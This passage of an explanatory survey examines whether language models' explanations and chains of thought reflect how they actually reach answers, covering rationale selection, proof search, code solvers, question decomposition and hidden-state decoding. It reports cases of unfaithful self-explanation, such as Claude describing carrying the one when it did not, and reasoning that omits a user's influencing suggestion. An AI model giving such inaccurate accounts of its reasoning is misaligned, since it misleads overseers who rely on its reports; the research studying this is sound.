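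quality = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation when the noise had a variance of 15. At a variance of 20, both turned into nonsense. The answers and explanations broke down together on all three datasets.

Their other test, feature importance agreement, asks whether the same input words matter to both outputs. If xᵢⱼ is the jth number in the vector for word i, the importance of that word is:

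importance of word i = Σⱼ |∂(output score) / ∂xᵢⱼ|

Each term measures how strongly the output's score would respond to a tiny change in one number. The researchers calculated importance separately for the answer and the explanation. They then hid the 10, 20 or 30 percent of words that mattered most to one output, retrained the model and measured how much worse the other output became. Hiding these words did more harm than hiding random words on all three datasets.

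Wiegreffe and colleagues treat passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful. Enough noise will ruin any two outputs that depend on the same question, so an unfaithful explanation could pass the noise test. It could also pass the other test, because a model could use the word "Barracuda" both to recall the record company directly and to write an explanation about Little Queen. The word would then matter to both outputs, even though the model didn't use Little Queen to reach its answer.

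### Explanations learned from answers alone

A model can also learn to write explanations without human-written examples, if training rewards explanations that lead to correct answers. Latcinnik and Berant (2020), in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*, trained one network to read a question and write a few words, and another to choose an answer with the help of those words. The only training signal was the correct answer.

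Choosing words complicates training, because training relies on calculating how small changes to the weights would affect the error, and a choice between two words can't change by a small amount. Latcinnik and Berant therefore passed the chosen words to the classifier but calculated the weight changes as if they had passed it a smooth mixture of possible words.

The researchers also had to stop the classifier from ignoring the generated words. When they used a strong language model as the classifier, it could answer without the words, which then became meaningless. So they trained it alongside a much simpler classifier that never saw the question and picked the choice whose word vectors were most similar to those of the generated words. The simple classifier could succeed only if the words were informative. The researchers then blanked out the words at test time to see whether the strong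 classifier used them.

| | Accuracy with the words | Accuracy with the words blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier trained alone | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Strong classifier trained with the simple one | 70.9% | 60.7% |

An ordinary model that gave no explanation scored 71.0 percent, so the second system lost almost no accuracy by providing explanations. The drop to 60.7 percent suggests that it relied on them, though the unfamiliar blank input may have caused part of the drop.

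The explanations are lists of words that read more like guesses at the answer than a derivation of it. Asked what would use a musical instrument, the model wrote "band concert orchestra music show", and the answer was "orchestra". Such a list can still expose a problem. For a question about when a hostess always smiled, the model wrote "dinner eat serve food meals" and then correctly chose "welcome guests". Latcinnik and Berant infer that the model confused a hostess with a waitress and got the answer right only because the other choices were weak.

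### Summarize-then-Answer

Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) trained the model in *Summarize-then-Answer* on answers and a small number of human explanations. They wanted explanations for HotpotQA that were shorter than the supporting sentences but easier to understand on their own. For example, a reader who sees only a supporting sentence that begins "His film roles include" can't tell whose roles they are. A summary could be just "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in The Golden Compass".

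Their system works in three steps:

1. A ranking model keeps three of the ten paragraphs. These include both supporting paragraphs for 97.4 percent of questions.
2. The explainer reads the question and the three paragraphs, and writes a short summary.
3. The reader receives the question and the summary, but not the paragraphs, and writes the answer.

The explainer began as a model trained to summarise news articles. Inoue and colleagues trained it further on 2,379 questions with derivations from R4C, and then on the rest of HotpotQA with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces different outputs, a formula gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

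For each question, the explainer wrote its usual summary, ê, and a randomly varied one, e′. With n as the number of words in e′ and r as the reward, the training minimised:

loss = −(1/n) × (r(e′) − r(ê)) × Σ log p(each word of e′)

Training made the varied summary's words more likely if it earned a higher reward than the usual summary, and less likely if it earned a lower one. The researchers also added a small penalty for departing from the human derivations. Without this penalty, the summaries became slightly shorter but less like the human ones, and answer F1 fell from 67.6 to 62.7.

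The reward combined nine scores. Some favoured short summaries that used new words but stayed relevant to the question and the paragraphs. Two measured whether the summary contained the correct answer and how well the reader answered from it. The rest favoured fluent, grammatical text. The researchers multiplied the scores and took the ninth root, so a zero on any score made the reward zero. For example, if there were only three scores, 0.9 for brevity, 0.8 for relevance and 1 for the answer, the reward would be the cube root of 0.72, or about 0.90. If the reader got the answer completely wrong, the reward would be 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.57.

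The reader at this stage was a model that had not been trained on HotpotQA. The researchers hoped it would have learned fewer of the dataset's shortcuts, and so would be less likely to answer correctly from a poor summary.

They compared the system with one that selected supporting sentences and passed them to the reader. Crowdworkers judged 200 explanations from each system on whether each was enough to answer its question.

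| Text given to the reader | Compression | Judged sufficient | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 1.0 | – | 64.2 |
| Selected sentences | 4.2 | 70.0% | 69.4 |
| Summaries before reinforcement learning | 11.2 | 71.5% | 65.6 |
| Summaries after reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 72.5% | 67.6 |

Compression is the length of the original text divided by the length of the explanation. The summaries were about a third as long as the selected sentences, but answer F1 was 1.8 points lower. The summaries were judged sufficient slightly more often, at 72.5 percent compared with 70.0 percent, but this is weak evidence because the difference is only five explanations out of 200. Crowdworkers judged 90 percent of human derivations sufficient.

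Inoue and colleagues suggest that the selected sentences led to better answers partly because they contained more clues that allowed shortcuts. The reader answered correctly from 27 of the 60 insufficient sets of sentences, but only 17 of the 55 insufficient summaries. This fits the earlier findings on disconnected reasoning, although the numbers are small.

Because the reader doesn't receive the paragraphs, the summary shows what information it had, apart from anything it learned in training. This holds even when the summary is false. For example, one summary gave 1996 as the release date of the game Icehouse pieces, when the paragraph gave 1987, and 1996 was the date the reader received.

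The summary doesn't show why the explainer wrote it. Training rewarded the explainer for including the correct answer in the summary, so it often has to find the answer before the reader begins, and it may do so by a shortcut. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations give the facts used but not how the system combined them. That makes the summaries justification explanations, even though the explainer was trained on the same kind of derivations that the 2019 paper called introspective.

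### From trained explainers to prompts and reasoning models

Large language models made most of these specially trained explainers unnecessary. A user can put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model follows their pattern without further training. If the examples give reasoning before the answer, the model does too, and its reasoning text is called a chain of thought. Lyu describes striking accuracy gains from this method on arithmetic and commonsense questions, whereas Camburu and colleagues had found that explaining first lowered accuracy.

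Lyu classes a chain of thought as a joint explanation because one model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and can still use the question when it answers. In one example, a boy with 13 Lego sets sells some of them for $15 each, buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. The task is to work out how many sets he still has, and the correct answer is 2. The model's reasoning treated all 13 sets as sold and added up some amounts of money to reach $200, and the model then answered 0. Lyu considers this unfaithful because the reasoning never mentions the answer, but the case is less clear than that because 0 does follow from selling all 13 sets.

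A model can also be prompted to answer first and explain afterwards. In *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) asked two small Gemma models to complete statements such as "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is". They then gave each model its own answer, such as Sweden, and asked for a short justification, which might name the director, Ingmar Bergman. They distinguish this kind of justification, which is meant only to explain the answer, from a chain of thought, which is meant to improve it.

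From 2024, developers also used reinforcement learning to train general-purpose models to write long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Summarize-then-Answer also learned to write text that led to correct answers, but Inoue and colleagues rewarded brevity and relevance too, and kept the text close to human derivations. A reward for the final answer alone favours any text that helps the model answer correctly, even if the text leaves out steps or includes steps the model doesn't use.

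A current reasoning model often explains itself twice, once in its chain of thought, e₁, and again in the reply to the user, e₂:

p(e₁, a, e₂ | x) = p(e₁ | x) × p(a | x, e₁) × p(e₂ | x, e₁, a)

If the reply gives the answer before the explanation, the chain of thought can affect the answer but the explanation can't. The explanation can also differ in content from the chain of thought, as Luo and colleagues found in their study of conflicting evidence.

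Some researchers still train models specifically to explain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, from November 2026, uses the same three groups as Lyu but draws on information about the model as well as human examples. It identifies the input words associated with the model's prediction, arranges them in a graph, and then trains the model to write explanations based partly on the graph. In another experiment, the highlighted words guide the model, without further training, to explain its uncertainty by pointing out where parts of the input agree or conflict. In both cases, the explanation can't be more faithful than the method that picks out the words.

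## Systems whose answer must come from the stated reasoning

The reader in Summarize-then-Answer could still see the question. In the strictest designs, which Lyu calls explain-then-predict, the step that chooses the answer receives only the explanation. A clue in the question can then affect the answer only by changing the explanation. Researchers call such explanations faithful by construction, because it is known from the system's design, rather than from a test, that the answer came from them.

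The guarantee doesn't cover how the system arrived at the explanation, since the step that writes it still reads the whole question.

### Selecting words, then predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks to predict the star ratings in beer reviews. A generator reads the review and selects some of its words, which the researchers call a rationale. An encoder receives only those words and predicts the rating for one aspect of the beer, such as its appearance. Nobody showed the networks which words to select. Training minimised this cost:

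cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches

A switch is a change from an unselected word to a selected one or back, so the last term favours whole phrases. For example, with λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are among the settings the researchers used, selecting "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" (six words, two switches) adds 0.003 to the cost. Six isolated words would add 0.009, about the same as the average squared error of a model that reads the full review (0.0087, with ratings rescaled to 0–1).

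There are too many possible selections to try, so during training the generator samples a few and becomes more likely to produce those that score well on the training objective. For appearance, the generator selected 14 percent of the words, and 96.3 percent of these were in sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. For palate, the figures were 7 and 80.2 percent. Lei and colleagues report that ratings based on the selected words were nearly as accurate as those based on the full text. On a second task, finding similar questions on a support forum, selecting about a third of the text worked slightly better than using the full body of the question.

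Unselected words cannot affect the encoder directly, but they can affect which words it receives. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how this can make a rationale misleading. The generator might predict the rating itself and indicate it by position, selecting words near the start of the review for a good rating and near the end for a bad one. The encoder could then predict the rating from the positions of the words without using their meaning.

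To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained another network to predict a system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' method, the network was right 69.1 percent of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50 percent. On a set of medical questions with three possible answers, it did no better than chance. The film result shows that the positions contain information about the decision, but not that the encoder used it. Some of that information could come from how the reviews are written, for instance if favourable reviewers tend to put their verdict in a different place from unfavourable ones.

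The other problem can arise even when the encoder interprets the words as intended. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that mentions Iran and says the writer was "disappointed" by the film's length. The generator classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but passes "disappointed" to the encoder. The encoder's prediction does depend on "disappointed", yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would reverse the result. Similarly, a generator that had memorised who released Barracuda could select only "Portrait Records", leaving the encoder with almost no other possible answer.

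These systems also lost accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg list increases in error of 7 to 160 percent for Lei and colleagues' method, depending on the dataset, compared with similar models that read the full text. The increase for beer reviews is 38 percent, a worse result than the original paper describes.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. A model first answers from the full text. A selector then looks for a short passage, and the system checks that the model gives the same answer from that passage alone. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the answer still comes from the full text. It also gives a weaker guarantee, since the passage is only evidence that would have been enough for the answer. The sentence that links Little Queen to Portrait Records might pass the check by itself, even though it never mentions the song.

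### Searching for a proof

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a system that answers a multiple-choice question by trying to prove each option. It has no passages to read, so the facts in its proofs come from the model's own memory. The system first turns each option into a statement, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity". One language model then does three jobs:

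1. It writes premises that might together entail the statement: "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity".
2. It scores from 0 to 1 whether each premise is true.
3. It scores from 0 to 1 whether the statement follows from the premises.

The researchers say the model "believes" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. They trained it on the trees in EntailmentBank and on faulty proofs that crowdworkers labelled. It needed the faulty proofs because a model trained only on good ones will write a proof of anything, for example that a rabbit has six legs because rabbits are animals and animals have six legs.

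The score of a proof is a product:

proof score = score of premise 1 × score of premise 2 × … × score of the inference

Suppose the model gives the statement about armour a score of only 0.60 when asked directly, but gives the premises 0.98 and 0.99 and the inference 0.97. (These numbers are invented.) The proof score is 0.94, so the proof has replaced an uncertain claim with two more certain ones. The system then tries to prove each premise the same way, and keeps a further step only if it raises the score. It returns the option with the highest-scoring proof.

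On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, this procedure was right 75.2 percent of the time, the same as when the model scored the options directly. On QuaRTz, which tests qualitative relationships, it scored 75.4 percent, against 74.1 for direct scoring. Using proofs therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it took about six minutes per question for proofs up to three steps deep.

Tafjord and colleagues also tried choosing the answer using either the proof or the direct score, whichever had higher confidence. This did not improve accuracy significantly, and it gave up the guarantee that the answer comes from the proof, because for 16.8 percent of the OpenBookQA questions the chosen answer might not be the one with the best proof.

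The system guarantees that the proof scores alone determine the answer. But those scores come from a neural network, and the proof doesn't explain why the network gave a premise 0.98 or why the model wrote those premises and not others. This matters most when a premise nearly repeats the statement, because the answer then depends on a single unexplained score. Such near-repetitions accounted for 20 percent of the 51 OpenBookQA questions that the proofs got wrong and the direct scores got right. A false premise caused another 33 percent, and in those cases the proof was useful because a reader could see the false belief that had led to the error.

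### Running the reasoning as code

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the answering network with an ordinary program. A language model translates the question into sub-questions in English, each with code. A solver, such as a Python interpreter, then runs the code to get the answer.

In one example, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to hospital, Dorothy's son Vincent turns up, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The model writes the code for two facts:

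- relation(Vincent, Dorothy) = son
- relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle) = daughter

The solver has a fixed rule that the son of a daughter is a grandson, so it returns "grandson". Anyone can rerun these steps and get the same result.

The researchers tested ten datasets with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and compared the results with an ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy rose on nine of them and fell on StrategyQA. Four of the results were:

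| Dataset | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Date Understanding | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

The solver helped most where the model couldn't calculate reliably. When Codex had to work out the result of its own code, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 50.8 points. StrategyQA questions depend more on knowing facts than on calculating, so a solver helps less. For this dataset the model also had to write Datalog, a logic programming language that was probably rare in its training text. Among the questions that chain of thought got right and the new method got wrong, 29 percent of the errors were syntax mistakes.

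The solver's steps are exact, but the code may contain facts that the model supplied from memory. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the densities of a pear and of water, and the solver only compares them. For Barracuda, the code could include the facts that the song is on Little Queen and that Portrait Records released the album, and the solver would join them correctly. But a model could have written the same code by starting from a memorised link between the song and the company. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation step remains opaque.

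People can read the English sub-questions, but the solver runs only the code, and in the main experiments nothing forced the code to match the sub-questions. A reasoning chain that produces the right answer can also still be wrong. Crowdworkers accepted only 66.7 percent of the chains behind correct StrategyQA answers. One chain, about whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, contained the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

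*Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This mixes two requirements, that the code explain the answer and that the code represent the question correctly. If the model mistranslates the question, only the second fails, because the solver still derives its answer from the code.

Much of the work on newer systems concerns the link between a problem's text and its translation into code. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) translates problems for several kinds of solver. In one example, the question is whether Stella is red, given that Stella is a "dumpus" and no dumpus is red. The invented word makes the problem hard to answer from memory, and every fact in the code has a matching sentence in the text. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026)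 loosens the logical rules in case the model has mistranslated something or the problem has no unique answer.

In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model receives the solver's error messages and rewrites its code until it runs or time runs out. The paper describes the output as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid solution. The output does follow logically from the code, but error messages reveal only code that fails to run. Code that swaps Dorothy and Gabrielle would run without errors and give the wrong relationship.

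### Answering sub-questions separately

A system can also restrict what the model sees without leaving ordinary language. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model split a question into sub-questions and answer each in a separate context, meaning a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the original question. They call this factored decomposition. Apart from general instructions and worked examples, the Barracuda question would go through it like this:

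| Step | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original question | "Which album is Barracuda on?" and "Which record company released that album?" |
| 2 | Only "Which album is Barracuda on?" | Little Queen |
| 3 | The original question, the sub-questions and the answer "Little Queen" | "Which record company released Little Queen?" |
| 4 | Only "Which record company released Little Queen?" | Portrait Records |
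| 5 | The original question and both sub-questions with their answers | Portrait Records |

The prompt in step 4 doesn't mention Barracuda, so the model can't answer it from a memorised link between the song and the company. If the model had named the wrong album in step 2, the error would probably have carried through to step 4, as it should if the answer follows from the written reasoning.

The final step is less secure because the model sees the original question again, and could ignore the sub-answers and name the company from memory. Steps 1 and 3 also include the question, so a model that already favoured one company could word a sub-question in a way that makes that company a more likely answer. The wording of a sub-answer could influence later steps in the same way, without a reader noticing. The words "Little Queen" also don't show how the model found the album.

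The researchers tested a model related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, including yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. They compared factored decomposition with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes the same kind of sub-questions and answers in a single context. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers never saw the model's reasoning mention the suggestion, so any loss of accuracy points to an influence the reasoning left out.

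| Method | Accuracy, all four datasets | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Points lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | 77.0% | 16.6 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 87.3% | 21.3 |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 86.7% | 29.1 |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 83.0% | 9.2 |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts was 4.2 points less accurate than using a chain of thought, losing about two thirds of the gain from reasoning, but it more than halved the effect of the wrong suggestion. Some effect remained, as one would expect, because the first and last steps can still see what the user wrote. Writing sub-questions in a single context made the model more susceptible to the suggestion, so the protection seems to come from the separation rather than the question-and-answer format.

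Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used a test devised by Tamera Lanham and colleagues that inserts a mistake into the reasoning. The final answer changed 33.6 percent of the time with separate contexts and 9.6 percent of the time with a chain of thought.

### Training models to answer from their reasoning

Researchers have since applied the principle to models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had Llama 3.1 8B write a chain of thought and then deleted the question before the model answered. The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

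reward = ln p(correct answer | new reasoning) − ln p₀(correct answer | original reasoning)

Here p is the trained model's probability and p₀ is the frozen copy's. The model earns a high reward only if its reasoning makes the correct answer likely when the model can't see the question. For comparison, the researchers trained a similar model that could still see the question when it answered.

| Dataset | Question visible | Question deleted |
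|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.7% | 55.5% |

The average loss is 3.6 points, but it is very uneven, and more than 13 points on MMLU is a high price.

A model could defeat this design by working out the answer while it reads the question and then writing it into the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues argue that hard problems require more computation than the network can do while reading, so it has to use the written steps. This argument is much weaker for questions like the one about Barracuda, where a model may recall the answer without any written steps. Viteri and colleagues also penalised text that the original model would have been unlikely to write, which discourages secret codes. Other models,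 even the much older GPT-2, could use the reasoning to predict answers, so it probably isn't written in one.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three properties that faithful reasoning needs. Reasoning is sufficient if the answer can be predicted from it, complete if the question adds no further information about the answer, and necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they write completeness as:

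I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The left side is the information the prompt gives about the answer once the reasoning is known. Deleting the question makes it exactly zero, but doesn't guarantee the other two properties. If the reasoning is vague, for instance, the model may have to guess, or may give the same answer whatever the reasoning contains.

Jia and colleagues leave the question visible and change only how the model learns. In their most successful method, only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to weight updates. On mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters trained this way became as accurate as one trained in the usual way. When the researchers added wrong hints to the problems, both models followed them about equally often. When the model trained with the new method followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, about 90 percent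 of the time. This share fell during ordinary training. The method makes faithful reasoning more likely but does not guarantee it, because the model can still answer directly from the question.

These two experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much performance the largest current models would lose under the strict designs. Some of the older losses have probably shrunk, since current models make far fewer syntax errors than Codex did. But a stronger model can work out more answers before it writes anything, so it can more easily write an explanation that fits an answer it already has.

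## What the model computes before it explains

If a model can answer the Barracuda question before it writes anything, its text can't show whether it used the album Little Queen to find the answer. Researchers have to look for the album in the model's hidden states. They usually ask two-hop questions and make the model answer immediately, so that any work on the first hop has to happen inside the network. They call this internal work latent reasoning.

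### Decoding and altering hidden states

Decoding turns a hidden state into words. The simplest method takes a hidden state from a middle layer and scores every word in the vocabulary, using the step that normally follows the last layer. If "Little" scores high at the word "Barracuda", the network may already represent the album *Little Queen* there.

A newer method, Patchscopes, uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. Researchers run the model on the question and copy the hidden state at "Barracuda". They then run the model on a second prompt, such as "What is the following?" followed by a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's hidden state with the copied one. If the model continues with "an album called Little Queen", the copied state probably contained information about the album. But it might have represented only the song, with the album's name added by the many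 layers it passes through in the second run.

Even perfect decoding shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The network might represent Little Queen because the training text often mentions the album with the song, but produce the answer through a direct link from the song to Portrait Records.

To show use, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. If h is the hidden state and v is the part of it that represents an album, they can swap one album for another:

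h′ = h − v(Little Queen) + v(another album)

If the model now names the other album's record company, it was using the album to answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may also have another way to get the same company. Replacing the whole hidden state is a weaker test than replacing only v, because the new state might already contain the other company's name.

### Two hops in one pass

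In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each hop separately with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop is to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder (the bridge entity), and the second is to recall his mother. For the first hop, they checked whether the hidden states pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder when the prompt described him than when it described someone else. For the second, they strengthened this signal and checked whether the model made better use of its stored information about his mother.

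The evidence was much better for the first hop. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning inside language models, summarises the finding that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason. The paper used Patchscopes and found that early layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. Each layer runs only once, so if the network identifies Little Queen too late, the layers that could have supplied its record company may already have run.

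They tested this idea by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the model again, a method they call back-patching. They tried many pairs of layers, and for up to 66 percent of the questions the model had got wrong, at least one pair produced the right answer. This is a lenient measure because only one pair had to work, but it still shows that the model often had the facts and had too few layers left to combine them.

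A chain of thought removes this obstacle. Once the model has written "Little Queen", the name enters the network at the first layer, and every layer is available for the second hop.

Models also differ in what they can combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without writing anything down. Pan and colleagues describe experiments that may help explain this. Small networks trained from scratch first memorised answers and only much later learned to combine facts. They learned this sooner when more of the training examples required it.

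With real facts, a model's success at combining two facts depends heavily on the kind of bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SOCRATES, which leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the two facts 80 percent of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5 percent of the time when it was a year.

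### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known experiment that alters a bridge entity. In it, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The bridge entity, Texas, appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers had trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from features that each respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or capital cities. For each prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features activated which others. In simplified form, the graph for Dallas has three steps:

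1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
3. The Texas and capital-naming features together raise the score of "Austin".

The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". They also swapped in features for other places, and when they used those for the Byzantine Empire, the model answered "Constantinople". If the model had relied only on the direct link from Dallas, its answer would have stayed the same.

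An explanation that said "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would therefore be largely faithful in this case, though it would leave out the shortcut. The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes.

### Carrying the one

The same paper describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model runs two calculations side by side. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

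When asked how it had found the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in schools. This is a valid derivation of the right answer, and it reads like an introspective explanation, but the researchers found no sign that the model had carried a 1.

There is evidence that the model's explanation of how it adds is false, whereas it was only unknown whether the crowdworker's two steps for Barracuda described a model. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition in another way during training. Ordinary training does not force a model's explanation to match its method.

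### Comparing the explanation with the hidden states

A few traced examples don't show how often explanations match what happens inside a model. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, a later version of their study of statements such as the one about the film Persona, compared the two for thousands of two-hop questions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model completes the statement, for example with "Sweden".
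2. The researchers ask it for a simple explanation, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, picks out the bridge entity that the explanation names, such as Ingmar Bergman.
3. Patchscopes decodes the first model's hidden states at the last piece of the word "Persona" in seven consecutive layers, with two attempts per layer.
4. If any of the decoded texts contains the bridge entity from the explanation, the explanation counts as faithful.

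The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and one Mistral model. The questions were hard for the models without written reasoning, and even the largest Gemma answered only 22.3 percent correctly. The researchers then analysed 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong answers from each model.

They sort the right answers into five cases. The percentages below are shares of each Gemma model's right answers, by number of parameters.

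| Researchers' name for the case | Bridge entity in the explanation | Found in the hidden states | 2 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable oracle | Correct | The same entity | 40.3% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| Explainer parrot | Correct | Not the correct entity | 17.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Alternative reasoning pathway | Wrong | The same wrong entity | 8.1% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
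| Deceptiveness or hallucination | Wrong or missing | The correct entity instead | 6.1% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Shortcut learning | Wrong or missing | Neither entity | 27.8% | 14.9% | 12.8% |

The "explainer parrot" case matters most to readers of explanations because nothing in the text looks wrong. In one example, the model correctly answered "Germany" and named the right director, Wim Wenders, in its explanation, but his name appeared in none of the decoded texts. The equivalent for Barracuda would be a model that retrieved Portrait Records directly and found Little Queen only when asked for an explanation.

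About 31 percent of explanations that named the correct bridge entity had no matching trace in the smallest Gemma model, compared with about 20 percent in the largest.

Some of the names for the cases are stronger than the evidence supports. One example of "deceptiveness or hallucination" is an explanation that didn't mention the novel *The Lost Honour of Katharina Blum*, although the researchers decoded its title from the hidden states, but leaving out a step is not necessarily deception.

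A missing trace is also weak evidence that the model skipped the first hop. The researchers examined only seven layers at one word position, and the largest Gemma model has 46 layers. They chose the layers based on *Hopping Too Late*. They acknowledge that their categories depend on how well Patchscopes can decode the hidden states, and they suggest that future work search for the relevant parts of the network automatically. When they reduced the search to a single hidden state, the faithfulness scores changed by only about 10 percent. This shows that the results hold up with fewer layers, but it doesn't show what they would have found in other layers or positions.

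Their own results on SOCRATES suggest that the decoding misses many bridge entities. Those questions are designed to exclude shortcuts, so a right answer should more often involve the bridge entity. But when the largest Gemma model answered them correctly, the correct bridge entity was decodable only 36.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.9 percent on the main set. The model answered only 3.4 percent of the SOCRATES questions correctly, so lucky guesses could also explain the lower rate.

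In the two-hop experiments, Bhan and colleagues decoded hidden states but did not alter them, so a match in the "reliable oracle" case shows that the bridge entity was present but not that it led to the answer. In the smallest Gemma model, they found the correct bridge entity for 48.3 percent of right answers and 47.4 percent of wrong ones, so its presence barely helps predict whether that model's answer will be right.

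### Do the labels help to find errors?

Bhan and colleagues also checked whether their faithfulness labels had any practical use. Suppose a model answers wrongly and its explanation names the wrong director. If the explanation is faithful, the error probably lies in the first hop, and telling the model who directed the film should help. If the explanation names the right director, the hint should help less. The researchers calculated this ratio separately for faithful and unfaithful explanations:

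R = accuracy with hint after a wrong bridge / accuracy with hint after a correct bridge

score = log( R for faithful explanations / R for unfaithful explanations )

A positive score means the explanations labelled faithful were better at locating the error. Of two similar tests, one gave the model the second fact as a hint and the other changed the second half of the question. Across the three tests and three Gemma models, eight of the nine scores were positive. On 352 questions where the researchers could also apply older methods, their method did best in six of nine comparisons. The labels therefore seem to contain some information about the model, although the margins vary widely.

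The researchers then tried to make explanations more faithful by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model writes. The vector came from the difference between the average hidden states for faithful and unfaithful explanations. In one example, the model had to name the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse. It correctly answered "William Chomsky" but explained that her husband was Morris Halle, another linguist. Noam Chomsky, her actual husband, appeared in the decoded hidden states, and after steering he also appeared in the explanation.

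Steering turned only about 9 to 11 percent of unfaithful explanations into faithful ones, by the researchers' measure. It worked best when the correct bridge entity was already decodable, and rarely worked on explainer parrots.

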